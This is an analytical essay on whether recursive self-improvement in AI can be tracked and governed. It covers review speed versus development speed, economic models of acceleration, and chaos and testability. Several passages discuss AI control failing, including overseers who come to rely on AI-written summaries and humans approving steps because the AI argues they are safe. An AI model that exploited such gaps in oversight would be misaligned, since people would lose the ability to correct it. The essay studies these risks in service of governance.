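# Whether self-improving AI can be tracked and governed when complex systems behave unpredictably

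## What self-improvement, control and emergence mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. For about sixty years it was mainly a topic for theorists. AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones, and people who study this disagree about whether anyone can track such a process and keep it within limits. One argument is that AI systems are complex systems, that complex systems behave unpredictably, and that nobody can control what nobody can predict. Whether this argument holds depends largely on the meanings of "self-improvement", "complex" and "control", all of which people use loosely.

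### Good's argument

The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

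A machine that is better than people at everything is, almost by definition, better at designing machines. An intelligence explosion also requires that each machine can design a still better one, that the gains don't shrink from one round to the next, and that the work doesn't stall while waiting for chips, electricity or slow experiments. Good's definition doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. It is also stricter than the argument requires, since a system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the same series of improvements.

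Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, whose behaviour his theory would only partly explain. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Self-editing programs, successors and automated research

The phrase "self-improving AI" suggests a program that rewrites its own code, and such programs exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the same terms are used for very different goals, from a model that corrects its own draft to a system that conducts AI research. The most literal self-rewriting happens in the harness, which is the standing instructions, tools, memory and control code that turn a bare model into an agent. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and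 checking the result. It can edit its harness much as a person edits a document, without changing the model inside, which is a very large set of numbers learned in training.

An AI that trains a successor makes a new model and can leave itself unchanged. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes trying this on a small scale. In one prompt without technical detail, he asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The AI did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, largely because computing power was limited. It could not have taken over the job of training models, so the episode shows an AI building a model, but not recursive self-improvement.

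AI research automation means handing AI research and development work over to AI systems, whether or not people still direct it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research. It divides the work roughly into scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and allocating computing power, and engineers' tasks, such as writing code, fixing bugs and assembling training data. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with the engineering. Some observers saw this as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others saw it as ordinary tool use, like replacing paper with spreadsheets.

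Self-improvement is recursive when the product of one round does the work of the next, even if no program edits itself. Suppose version 1 of a model writes the training code and runs the experiments that a company uses to build version 2, and version 2 then does the same work better for version 3. This process is recursive even though version 1 never changed its own code. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* makes a similar point, criticising the older picture of a single intelligence that improves itself. Self-modification is also not enough to make a process recursive, since an agent could rewrite its instructions every night without getting any better at rewriting them. A rule against self-modifying code would therefore miss the method that companies are actually using.

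Sources disagree about how much human involvement RSI allows. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 reserves the term for full automation with no human intervention. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, likewise uses it to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows human approval but requires that the system also revise the procedure by which it improves. Conitzer took part in a working group on the conditions for going ahead with RSI, whose members soon found they needed to define the term more clearly. He observes that if a process counts as RSI even when people are still necessary for some of the steps, RSI already seems to be happening.

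### One cycle of improvement

Pu and colleagues divide improvement into four stages and illustrate them with a coding agent that keeps submitting changes to a program without testing them.

1. **Find a weakness.** The system goes through the record of its work and identifies the habit of skipping tests.
2. **Propose a change.** It drafts a new standing instruction: run the tests before submitting.
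3. **Evaluate it.** It tries the instruction on coding tasks held back for the purpose. A full evaluation also checks that performance has not slipped elsewhere.
4. **Adopt it.** The instruction becomes part of the successor and affects everything the successor does afterwards.

The same weakness has deeper remedies. The agent could leave its instructions alone and revise the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. Or it could revise the procedure by which it comes up with such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidates. Pu and colleagues write these layers as

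$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad (B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1}).$$

$t$ counts the cycles, and $h$ is whatever carries out the task, including the agent's instructions. $B$ stands for the choices that govern how $h$ learns, such as the rule for selecting training examples, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process under those choices. $U$ is the procedure that revises $B$. $E$ and $F$ are new experience and feedback. In conventional machine learning, engineers choose $B$ and keep it fixed during training. Automated machine learning lets a program choose parts of $B$ but keeps $U$ fixed. In the equation on the right, $U$ appears on both sides because the current procedure produces its own replacement. Pu and colleagues require this for RSI.

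Even in their recursive example, the task, the budget and the standard for accepting a change are set from outside the system and stay fixed. Chen and colleagues divide the field mainly by whether the test for improvement is fixed in this way. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external test. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the test, so a rising score may mean only that it has changed what it counts as better. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind.

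People can play different roles in the cycle. Chen and colleagues describe a human "in the loop", who reviews each change, and a human "on the loop", who audits results and decides on release while automatic tests do the scoring. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. At the AI companies, people have withdrawn most from the middle of the cycle. In one project that Anthropic describes, agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. People and AI now share the work of evaluation. An AI reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in, and the people who also review code have become a bottleneck.

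GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. AISI reported at the end of November that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so recursive self-improvement (RSI) in its strict sense has not arrived.

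### The vocabulary of complexity

A **complex system** has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to derive from the individual parts. In a football match, for example, a coach may know the speed, habits and instructions of all 22 players and still be unable to predict the score, because what each player does depends on what the others have just done. A mechanical watch also has many parts, but it is not complex in this sense because a watchmaker can derive the movement of its hands from the gears.

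**Nonlinear** means that effects are not proportional to their causes. Suppose a supermarket checkout can serve an average of 60 customers an hour, and arrivals and serving times vary at random. In the simplest queueing model, if 30 customers arrive an hour, each spends an average of about 2 minutes there, and two more arrivals an hour add about nine seconds. If 57 arrive an hour, the average time is 20 minutes, and two more arrivals an hour raise it to an hour.

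**Combinatorial growth** is the rapid rise in the number of possible combinations as parts are added. A pizzeria with 10 toppings can make 1,024 pizzas, counting the plain one. With 20 toppings it can make over a million, and with 30 over a billion. Software with 30 yes-or-no settings has just as many configurations, and no one will test them all. Sometimes a few tests are enough. An engineer checking whether a bridge will hold can consider the worst loads and ignore the other arrangements of lorries.

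**Emergent behaviour** is behaviour of a whole system that its designers did not specify and that no part shows alone. On a crowded motorway, one driver brakes lightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and half a kilometre back the traffic stops without an accident. The jam then moves backwards along the road, although every car in it is heading forwards. Emergent behaviour can still be predicted to a fair degree. Traffic engineers don't know which driver will brake, but they know roughly how dense traffic must be for such jams to form, and they lower speed limits to prevent them.

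All of these terms plausibly apply to AI that builds AI. A large model contains a huge number of interacting parts before any self-improvement begins. Repeated revision adds more interactions, because models, training data, tests, agents and staff affect one another from cycle to cycle. Even the instruction to run tests may change the experience the coding agent later collects, and so what it learns. But the terms describe a general kind of system, and we can't tell from them how far a particular system will stray from what its builders expect.

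### Control, tracking and governing

Control is the ability to keep a system within chosen limits, including by correcting or stopping it. Tracking means measuring how capable a system is, how fast it is changing and who or what is changing it. Governing means setting rules for the process, with people or institutions able to enforce them. One can have some of these without the others. A company may track its own systems closely while no outside rule binds it, and a government may pass a rule without the measurements needed to detect a breach. Toner and colleagues warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them. The company might still have control in that case, but no one else would be tracking or governing the research.

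Control can mean several things. The strongest form is the ability to say in advance everything the system will do. A weaker form guarantees that certain things will never happen and leaves the rest open. Weaker still is the ability to notice when the system departs from its intended behavior and bring it back. The weakest is the ability to switch it off. The last two forms don't require predicting what the system will do next.

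So being unpredictable implies being uncontrollable only if control means full prediction. Under any weaker definition of control, the argument needs another premise, such as that errors spread faster than anyone can correct them, or that nobody would notice in time to stop. Those premises may well be true of RSI, but they are claims about speed and detection, which can be tested against evidence in a way that a general appeal to complexity cannot.

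The modest forms of control can also be ineffective, because a power to refuse is of little use to people who have no independent grounds for refusing. Conitzer imagines people who keep the right to approve every step but no longer understand what is going on, and who let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the person "high-risk", and he doubts that the judge will often go against that label.

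Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the relation between capability and control as a gap,

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}$ for everything that companies, states and technical safeguards can together do to understand those systems, watch them, hold them back and interrupt them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can yet calculate with it. Nor does a widening gap prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare, while a gap that holds steady may already be unsafe.

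Whether people can keep RSI within limits depends on five abilities: predicting what a system and its successors will do, proving that some property survives every revision, correcting the system when it departs from what people want, measuring what it can do and how fast it is changing, and stopping it. Correction requires measurement, because people cannot correct an error they have not detected. Stopping also requires measurement, along with a working switch and someone with the authority and will to use it. Neither correction nor stopping requires predicting the system's every move, and a proof can sometimes hold for a system whose detailed behaviour nobody can predict.

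## Why AI that builds its successor differs from other engineered products

People already keep aircraft and power stations within limits, and these are very complicated machines. Anyone who thinks the same methods would fail for RSI needs to explain what is different about it. The usual explanation goes roughly like this:

1. A bridge or an aircraft has a fixed design. Engineers test it in the form in which people will use it, and its designers understand how it works.
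2. Because of this, a test done this year is good evidence about the product next year.
3. A self-improving system is product and producer at once, since what it makes is its own next version.
4. Each revision can therefore outdate the last safety test, change the system that does the testing, and go beyond what the makers understand.
5. So evidence about one version does not carry over to the next, and people need fresh evidence every time.
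6. New versions will arrive faster than people can gather that evidence.

If all of this is true, people will sooner or later be running a system without good evidence that it is safe. This doesn't show that the system is dangerous, but engineers normally keep a machine out of service until they have such evidence. The conclusion depends heavily on the claim about speed. If a system replaced itself only once a decade, its makers would have years to examine each version, even if everything else on the list were true of it.

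Aircraft also change over decades, as manufacturers revise their engines, wiring and software. Regulators re-examine the changed parts and whatever those parts affect, and they can accept old evidence for the rest because engineers can identify what a change affects. Retraining a large model can alter most of its parameters at once, and nobody can list the behaviours that stayed the same. An edit to an agent's written instructions is easier to examine, though even a short sentence can have wide effects. How much of the old evidence still applies therefore depends on the kind of revision.

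### A fresh guarantee for every version

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has compared the problem of keeping AI safe to perpetual motion. In a 2024 remark that opens the essay *Designing for perpetual control*, he describes AI as software that keeps learning and rewriting its code indefinitely. In his view, developers who promise to keep it safe are promising a "perpetual safety device", which would guarantee that every new iteration is as safe as the last. The essay also argues that if only a tiny fraction of the paths open to a self-modifying machine are safe, the machine will end up on an unsafe one given enough time.

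Whether that happens depends on how the risk changes from version to version. Let $p_i$ be the chance that version $i$ fails catastrophically, given that the earlier versions did not. The chance of getting through $n$ versions is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

If each version carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through 100 versions is about 37%, and it falls towards zero as more are built. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each version, the chance of getting through any number of versions stays above 98%. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no known law stops the risk per version from falling. The essay attributes the failure of engineers' corrections to "complex evolutionary dynamics" without showing that the corrections must fail. One reader replied that humanity also seems to be a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic would apply to people. But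 the risk could just as well rise as versions become more capable, and a risk that seems tolerable for one release may be intolerable if a company takes it every month.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts software that changes itself into three kinds, based on what the changes achieve. Some programs only modify themselves, like a computer virus that rewrites its code to escape detection but still does the same thing. Others improve themselves in a limited way, like a genetic algorithm, which generates variants of a solution, keeps the best and repeats. It is unlikely to turn into a fundamentally better algorithm, and its gains shrink once it has found the easy ones. Yampolskiy reserves the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for software that gets better at getting better and can repeatedly replace its algorithm with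 a completely different one. Engineering a faster type of memory would count as RSI, but buying more memory would not. He knew of no working example when he wrote the paper.

A proof that a program is safe covers only particular source code, so each change requires a new proof. Yampolskiy suspects that this proof would be easier for slightly modified code than for completely new code. If so, earlier proofs would help least with the complete replacements that make software recursive in his sense. He leaves open whether some parts, such as the encoded goals or the module that checks revisions, would have to stay the same through every revision.

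Much of the paper is about why RSI might stall. Physics limits how much any computer can compute. Some problems, such as checkers, already have an optimal solution that extra intelligence can't improve. It may also be unclear whether a change is an improvement, for instance when one version is better at chess and the other at poker. And a system that builds a cleverer successor would have to test intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do. Human examiners have the same difficulty. This might stop the improvement, or the system might adopt successors that neither it nor anyone else has properly tested. Even if there is a ceiling, Yampolskiy thinks current systems are probably so far below it that improved versions could still look superintelligent to people.

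He also sketches a proof that intentional RSI is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem but can rewrite itself into a program that can. The rewriting would be part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along, a contradiction. The argument works only if a program's current abilities include those of every program it could become. By that standard, a person who can build a crane can already lift ten tonnes. The difference between having an ability and being able to acquire it matters a great deal to anyone responsible for safety.

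### When review takes longer than development

A numerical example makes the claim about speed easier to judge. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop version 1, and each version halves the time needed for the next. Suppose also that examiners need 2 months per version and work on one version at a time.

| Version | Development time (months) | Ready at month | Review ends at month |
|---|---|---|---|
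| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 23 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 23.25 | 27 |

From the fourth cycle on, review takes longer than development. Version 4 is ready before the examiners have finished with version 3, and the backlog then grows. If the halving continued forever, the company would produce infinitely many versions before month 24, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never exceeds 24. In practice something would stop the halving. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers one possible limit, the time it takes to train a new system. If a full cycle, including training, could never take less than 3 months, the examiners would keep up indefinitely. They would also keep up if each cycle took longer than the last, say 12 months, then 15, then 19.

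The table assumes that development doesn't wait for review. If the company starts each version only after the previous one has passed, the first approval comes after 14 months, and the next three follow at intervals of 8, 5 and 3.5 months. The interval never falls below 2 months, so review time limits the pace and the acceleration levels off. But by the fourth version, review takes up more than half of the cycle. A competitor that skipped it could move more than twice as fast, so the company would have a growing incentive to shorten the review.

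Two months may also be optimistic, since there is more to review as AI does more of the work. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would write around a trillion a day. A thousand people working full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, that share would fall to about a millionth in four years.

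The volume of material to check makes self-improving AI different from other engineered products only in degree. Managers of large companies don't read every email, and aircraft inspectors don't look at every rivet. They manage because they have a fairly good idea of where trouble tends to show up and can trust the people who write the summaries. Lermen's more serious point is that AI would have to write the summaries of self-improving AI's work, so people would depend on a reliable, aligned overseer that alignment research has yet to produce.

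### The economics of acceleration

Whether cycles shorten or lengthen depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more of the research, but the remaining discoveries get harder because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the gains from better AI outweigh the growing difficulty. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems can speed up progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, don't grow.

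They measure progress in software by algorithmic efficiency, $A$. If $A$ triples, a developer needs only a third of the computing power to train an equally capable model. $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which people and AI systems add to it, and $C$ is the capability of the AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1% and nothing else changes. Progress accelerates by itself if

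$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. Past discoveries can provide foundations for further work or use up the easy ideas. The product $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the sum of these two terms is 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. The growth rate rises if the sum is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

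In the review example, let one cycle be the time it takes to double efficiency, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be the total on the left. Each cycle then lasts $2^{1-\mathcal{E}}$ times as long as the one before it. The 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months in the table require $\mathcal{E} = 2$. If $\mathcal{E} = 1$, every cycle takes 12 months, and if $\mathcal{E} = 0.5$, the cycles take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months.

Lermen's simple model, $dC/dt = kC$, makes progress proportional to current capability. Capability then grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. This is the borderline between growth whose doubling time lengthens and growth whose doubling time shortens. Examiners could still be too slow to keep up if the doubling time were short from the start, but not because the cycles were getting shorter.

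Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort seems to have produced an equal percentage increase in efficiency. By their estimates, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for AI capabilities. For the process to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point with continuous compounding.

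The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain. The economists think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would come to only about 9% per point. They conclude that the acceleration has not been self-sustaining over this period. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect each point to add more now than it used to.

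GovAI bases its case for an intelligence explosion on the number of researchers. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. A company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and these copies would build better systems that expand the workforce further. Dong Jing (2026) reports the paper's estimates for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The figure of millions assumes AI that matches the best human researchers and costs about as much to run as today's frontier models. Historical data from three areas of AI research put the return to research effort at about 1.2 to 1.9, meaning a 10% increase in effort has gone with a 12% to 19% improvement in the software. If AI did all of the research and returns stayed this high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

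Cunningham and colleagues use a return of about 1. A return of 1.2 would lower their threshold from 15% per index point to about 13%, and a return of 1.9 would lower it to about 8%, slightly below their estimate for recent models. The estimates come from different measures of progress, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how sensitive the answer is to the return, which nobody knows well. The five-week figure and the 9% could both be right, because the first describes a world in which AI does all the research and the second describes companies in which people still do much of it.

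*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the GovAI paper, all in a personal capacity. The headline's warning comes from that paper. By the time an explosion is visible, governments may have too little time left to respond, which is essentially the same problem as in the review example.

GovAI describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and several bottlenecks, including computing power, could break the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs. If a million AI researchers each need computers to test their ideas, most will have to wait. The shortage matters less if better thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence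 Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether it can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of its model gave different results.

Uneven progress could also slow self-improvement. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls only to 50.5% of what it was, because the other process still needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this, which stall until AI also improves the neglected part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think that agents have so far found only the easiest improvements, the equivalent of low-hanging apples. AI could also become very good at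 improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop that works in the opposite direction, in which higher output pays for further research. This could relieve a shortage of chips, though more slowly than software can change. Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold write in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That seems fair. The economics doesn't establish that new versions will arrive faster than examiners can assess them, but it gives no strong reason to count on examiners keeping up.

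### Compilers, chips, livestock and companies

Some existing software is both product and producer, yet its ability to improve itself is very limited. A compiler translates source code written by people into instructions a machine can run, and programmers routinely use compilers to compile themselves. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that also makes programs faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds, for a total of about 24%. The compiler gets faster, but it applies the same fixed set of optimizations each time, so it never gets better at finding improvements.

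Chip design has involved feedback for decades, because engineers design new chips with software that runs on earlier ones. The designs contain far more detail than any one person can take in. Yet semiconductor progress has needed more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect of past discoveries is well below the level that would sustain acceleration. They also point out that most technologies arguably involve some feedback. Better chips help engineers, but they don't take over most of what engineers do. If AI does, the feedback becomes much stronger. This is a difference of degree, but if the feedback passed the level needed to sustain acceleration, growth would speed up by itself instead of slowing down without ever more effort.

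Selective breeding shows that people can steer something they don't understand. Farmers bred cattle and wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes, by keeping the plants and animals they liked. This also had unwanted side effects. For example, many chickens bred for rapid growth had legs that could barely carry them. Breeders could cope with these side effects and their own limited understanding because the time between generations stayed about the same and the animals had no part in choosing which of them to breed.

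The closest precedent for AI that builds its successor is a company that improves its own research. It hires better scientists, who develop better methods and tools, and it may replace the managers who judge the results, so the tester can change as well as the product. Such companies haven't pulled far ahead of all their competitors, partly because good researchers take years to train and can't be copied. AI systems that do research would not have these limits. Dong, citing the GovAI paper, reports that an upgrade to the underlying model could in principle reach every copy at once.

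Outsiders can also check on a company. An auditor may know less than the staff about the business, but can question them and usually understand the answers. In the other cases, programmers judge the compiler, engineers test the chip and farmers choose the bull, and none of them risks being less capable than what they judge. An AI successor could be better than its examiners at examining, and could also do that work in their place. This looks like a difference in kind. The people who run a company still decide whether to let AI judge AI, at least for as long as they can tell a good judgment from a bad one.

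### Many services or one self

Some critics think the argument assumes the wrong kind of system. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejects the idea of a single opaque agent that improves itself. He describes AI research as a set of tasks that developers can automate with many specialised tools. In his account, improvement happens across the whole collection, and agents are one of its possible products. Drexler argues that strongly self-modifying agents would become less useful even as they became easier to build. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, similarly expect growth in intelligence to be plural and social, with people deeply involved.

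Drexler also separates taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it. He thinks people can guide and monitor from outside the central research loop without slowing basic research. This would ease the conflict between review and speed, as long as the monitors could still understand what they saw. Applications that act on the world raise other concerns, in his view.

Drexler's account weakens the claim that product and producer are one, and it gives people more places to inspect and intervene. But the economic condition for self-sustaining acceleration is the same whether the research comes from a single agent or a thousand tools. Drexler also warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needs further study. The tools may also be less independent than they look. A company can use one model, under three different sets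 of instructions, to write code, review it and analyse the experiments, and all three services may share the model's blind spots.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that today's agents are typically many instances of the same trained model, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He argues that a loop closed off from new input amplifies itself into noise, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. To keep improving, it needs a source of varied input and a signal that can stand in for human judgment. Models have recently improved most where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and Salvaggio doubts that this carries over to the other abilities research requires.

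Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published. The human scientists graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed to use feedback properly and didn't abandon approaches that clearly weren't working. This is good evidence against leaving those agents to run research on their own. It is less informative about how companies actually work, with people picking the questions and abandoning failed approaches while AI does more and more of the rest. Improvement can compound that way too, and the people involved supply much of the outside judgment that Salvaggio finds missing.

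So the "self" may be a model, a model with its tools and instructions, or a company with its staff, data and computers. Yampolskiy ran into the same problem in 2015, because software that replaces most of its code in every generation has no obvious self left to improve. The choice matters for safety testing, because examiners who test only the model will not notice when a company swaps the AI that reviews its code or stops asking its scientists which experiments are worth running. Either change could affect the next version.

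## How far complex systems can be predicted

Examiners would worry less about a backlog if they could predict what a successor AI would do. People who doubt that this is possible usually point to complexity, which can mean four things. A system may magnify tiny errors, have too many combinations of parts to test, behave as a whole in ways that nobody can work out from the parts, or create new parts that nobody anticipated. Each of these rules out some predictions but not others.

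### Errors that double

The logistic map is a one-line rule that mathematicians use to study chaos. Pick a number between 0 and 1 and apply the rule over and over:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n).$$

Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. Nothing in it is random, so anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 gets the same numbers. But suppose we forecast from 0.3 when the true starting value is 0.300001. *Lyapunov Exponent* (Knill, 2005) proves that for almost every starting point, a small error doubles at each step, on average. After 20 steps, the error of one millionth has grown about a million times and is as wide as the whole interval, so the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value ten times as accurately extends the forecast by only about three steps.

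Yet mathematicians know the long-run behaviour of the map exactly. For almost every starting point, the share of time that the sequence spends near each value settles down to the density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}},$$

a formula that Knill (2005), in *Invariant Measures*, also gives. The average is therefore ½. The sequence spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. University of Victoria's *Ergodic Theory* checks this with the first 100,000 values from a start of 0.3, and their histogram has the smooth shape that the theory predicts. So someone who has no idea what step 50 will bring can still say a good deal about the first million steps taken together.

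Some properties of the map, called invariants, hold at every step. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $x(1-x)$ is between 0 and ¼, so the next value is also between 0 and 1. An engineer who only needed the number to stay below 1.1 could prove that it does with one line of algebra and wouldn't need a forecast.

However, the guarantee depends on the rule staying the same. If the 4 is changed to 4.01 and the starting value is 0.5, the first value is 1.0025, barely outside the interval, and the seventh is below −150. If a self-improving system can revise its own rules, someone also has to prove that the revisions will preserve the property.

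The atmosphere may be harder to forecast than the logistic map. Each extra decimal place of accuracy extends a forecast of the map by the same three steps, but in the atmosphere very small errors grow faster than larger ones, so each improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by less. Work going back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports starting conditions from which a machine-learning model tracked real weather for at least 33 days. This makes the two-week limit look less firm, although the researchers adjusted the starting conditions after the event, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, and the improvement was smaller in a second weather model.

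### More combinations than anyone can test

Thirty components form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three, and 1,073,741,824 subsets of all sizes. At one test a second, an engineer could test every pair in about seven minutes, but testing every subset would take 34 years. With 60 components, testing every pair would take half an hour, and testing every subset would take more than twice the age of the universe.

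This makes it impossible to test every interaction, but engineers rarely need to. Suppose each of the 30 components can be on or off, and that faults arise only when two components clash. Each test of the whole system covers one on-off combination for each of the 435 pairs, and eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four combinations for every pair. Those tests could easily miss a fault that requires five components to be in particular states, so the method is reliable only if the assumption about how faults arise is correct.

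Having many parts can make a system easier to predict. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about $10^{25}$ air molecules, each on a path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A heating engineer can still predict the room's temperature because the differences between molecules average out. Averaging works less well when one part can change the whole system, as when a single line of bad code brings down a website.

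Modular design is the usual remedy. Engineers can divide the 30 components into six groups of five. Each group has 32 on-off combinations, so the six groups need 192 tests. Treating each group as a single unit that is on or off adds another 64, for a total of 256 tests instead of a billion. But this works only if the groups affect one another through a few known connections. A toaster and a kettle seem separate, for example, but together they can blow a fuse they share. Engineers must also be able to describe what passes through each connection without looking inside the group.

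AI developers can build in some modularity by giving each agent its own permissions, budget and log, and by testing the agents separately before connecting them. But agents that share a model also share its blind spots, so they are not fully separate modules. A system that redesigns itself purely for performance might also merge two modules to run faster, and the old test plan would not cover the merged version. People could forbid such mergers if they were willing to accept a slower system.

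### Wholes that differ from their parts

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Chemists learned by studying sugar that the much larger sugar molecules made by living things stay either left-handed or right-handed, although the underlying laws treat left and right alike. He thought each new scale needs its own concepts and research, so biology is more than applied chemistry.

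Philosophers distinguish two kinds of emergence. Behaviour is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts and their interactions, but people can discover it only by simulating the system. A traffic jam is weakly emergent, since a simulation of individual drivers produces one. Behaviour is *strongly emergent* if nobody could derive it from the parts, even with complete knowledge and an unlimited computer. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent.

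Any output of an AI system is at most weakly emergent, because a computer derives it step by step from the parameters and the input. Examiners can therefore copy the whole system and run the copy somewhere safe, which meteorologists can't do with the weather. If they reproduce the conditions exactly, including any random numbers, the copy will do what the original would have done. But they can't try every input or copy the customers, competitors and other AI systems that the original will meet. They also have to wait for the copy to finish, so a test that takes as long as the work itself gives little warning.

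Sometimes there may be no quicker way. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its state after a million steps any faster than by working through a million steps. People often confuse this with chaos. The logistic map is chaotic, but it has a shortcut:

$$x_n = \sin^2\!\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right).$$

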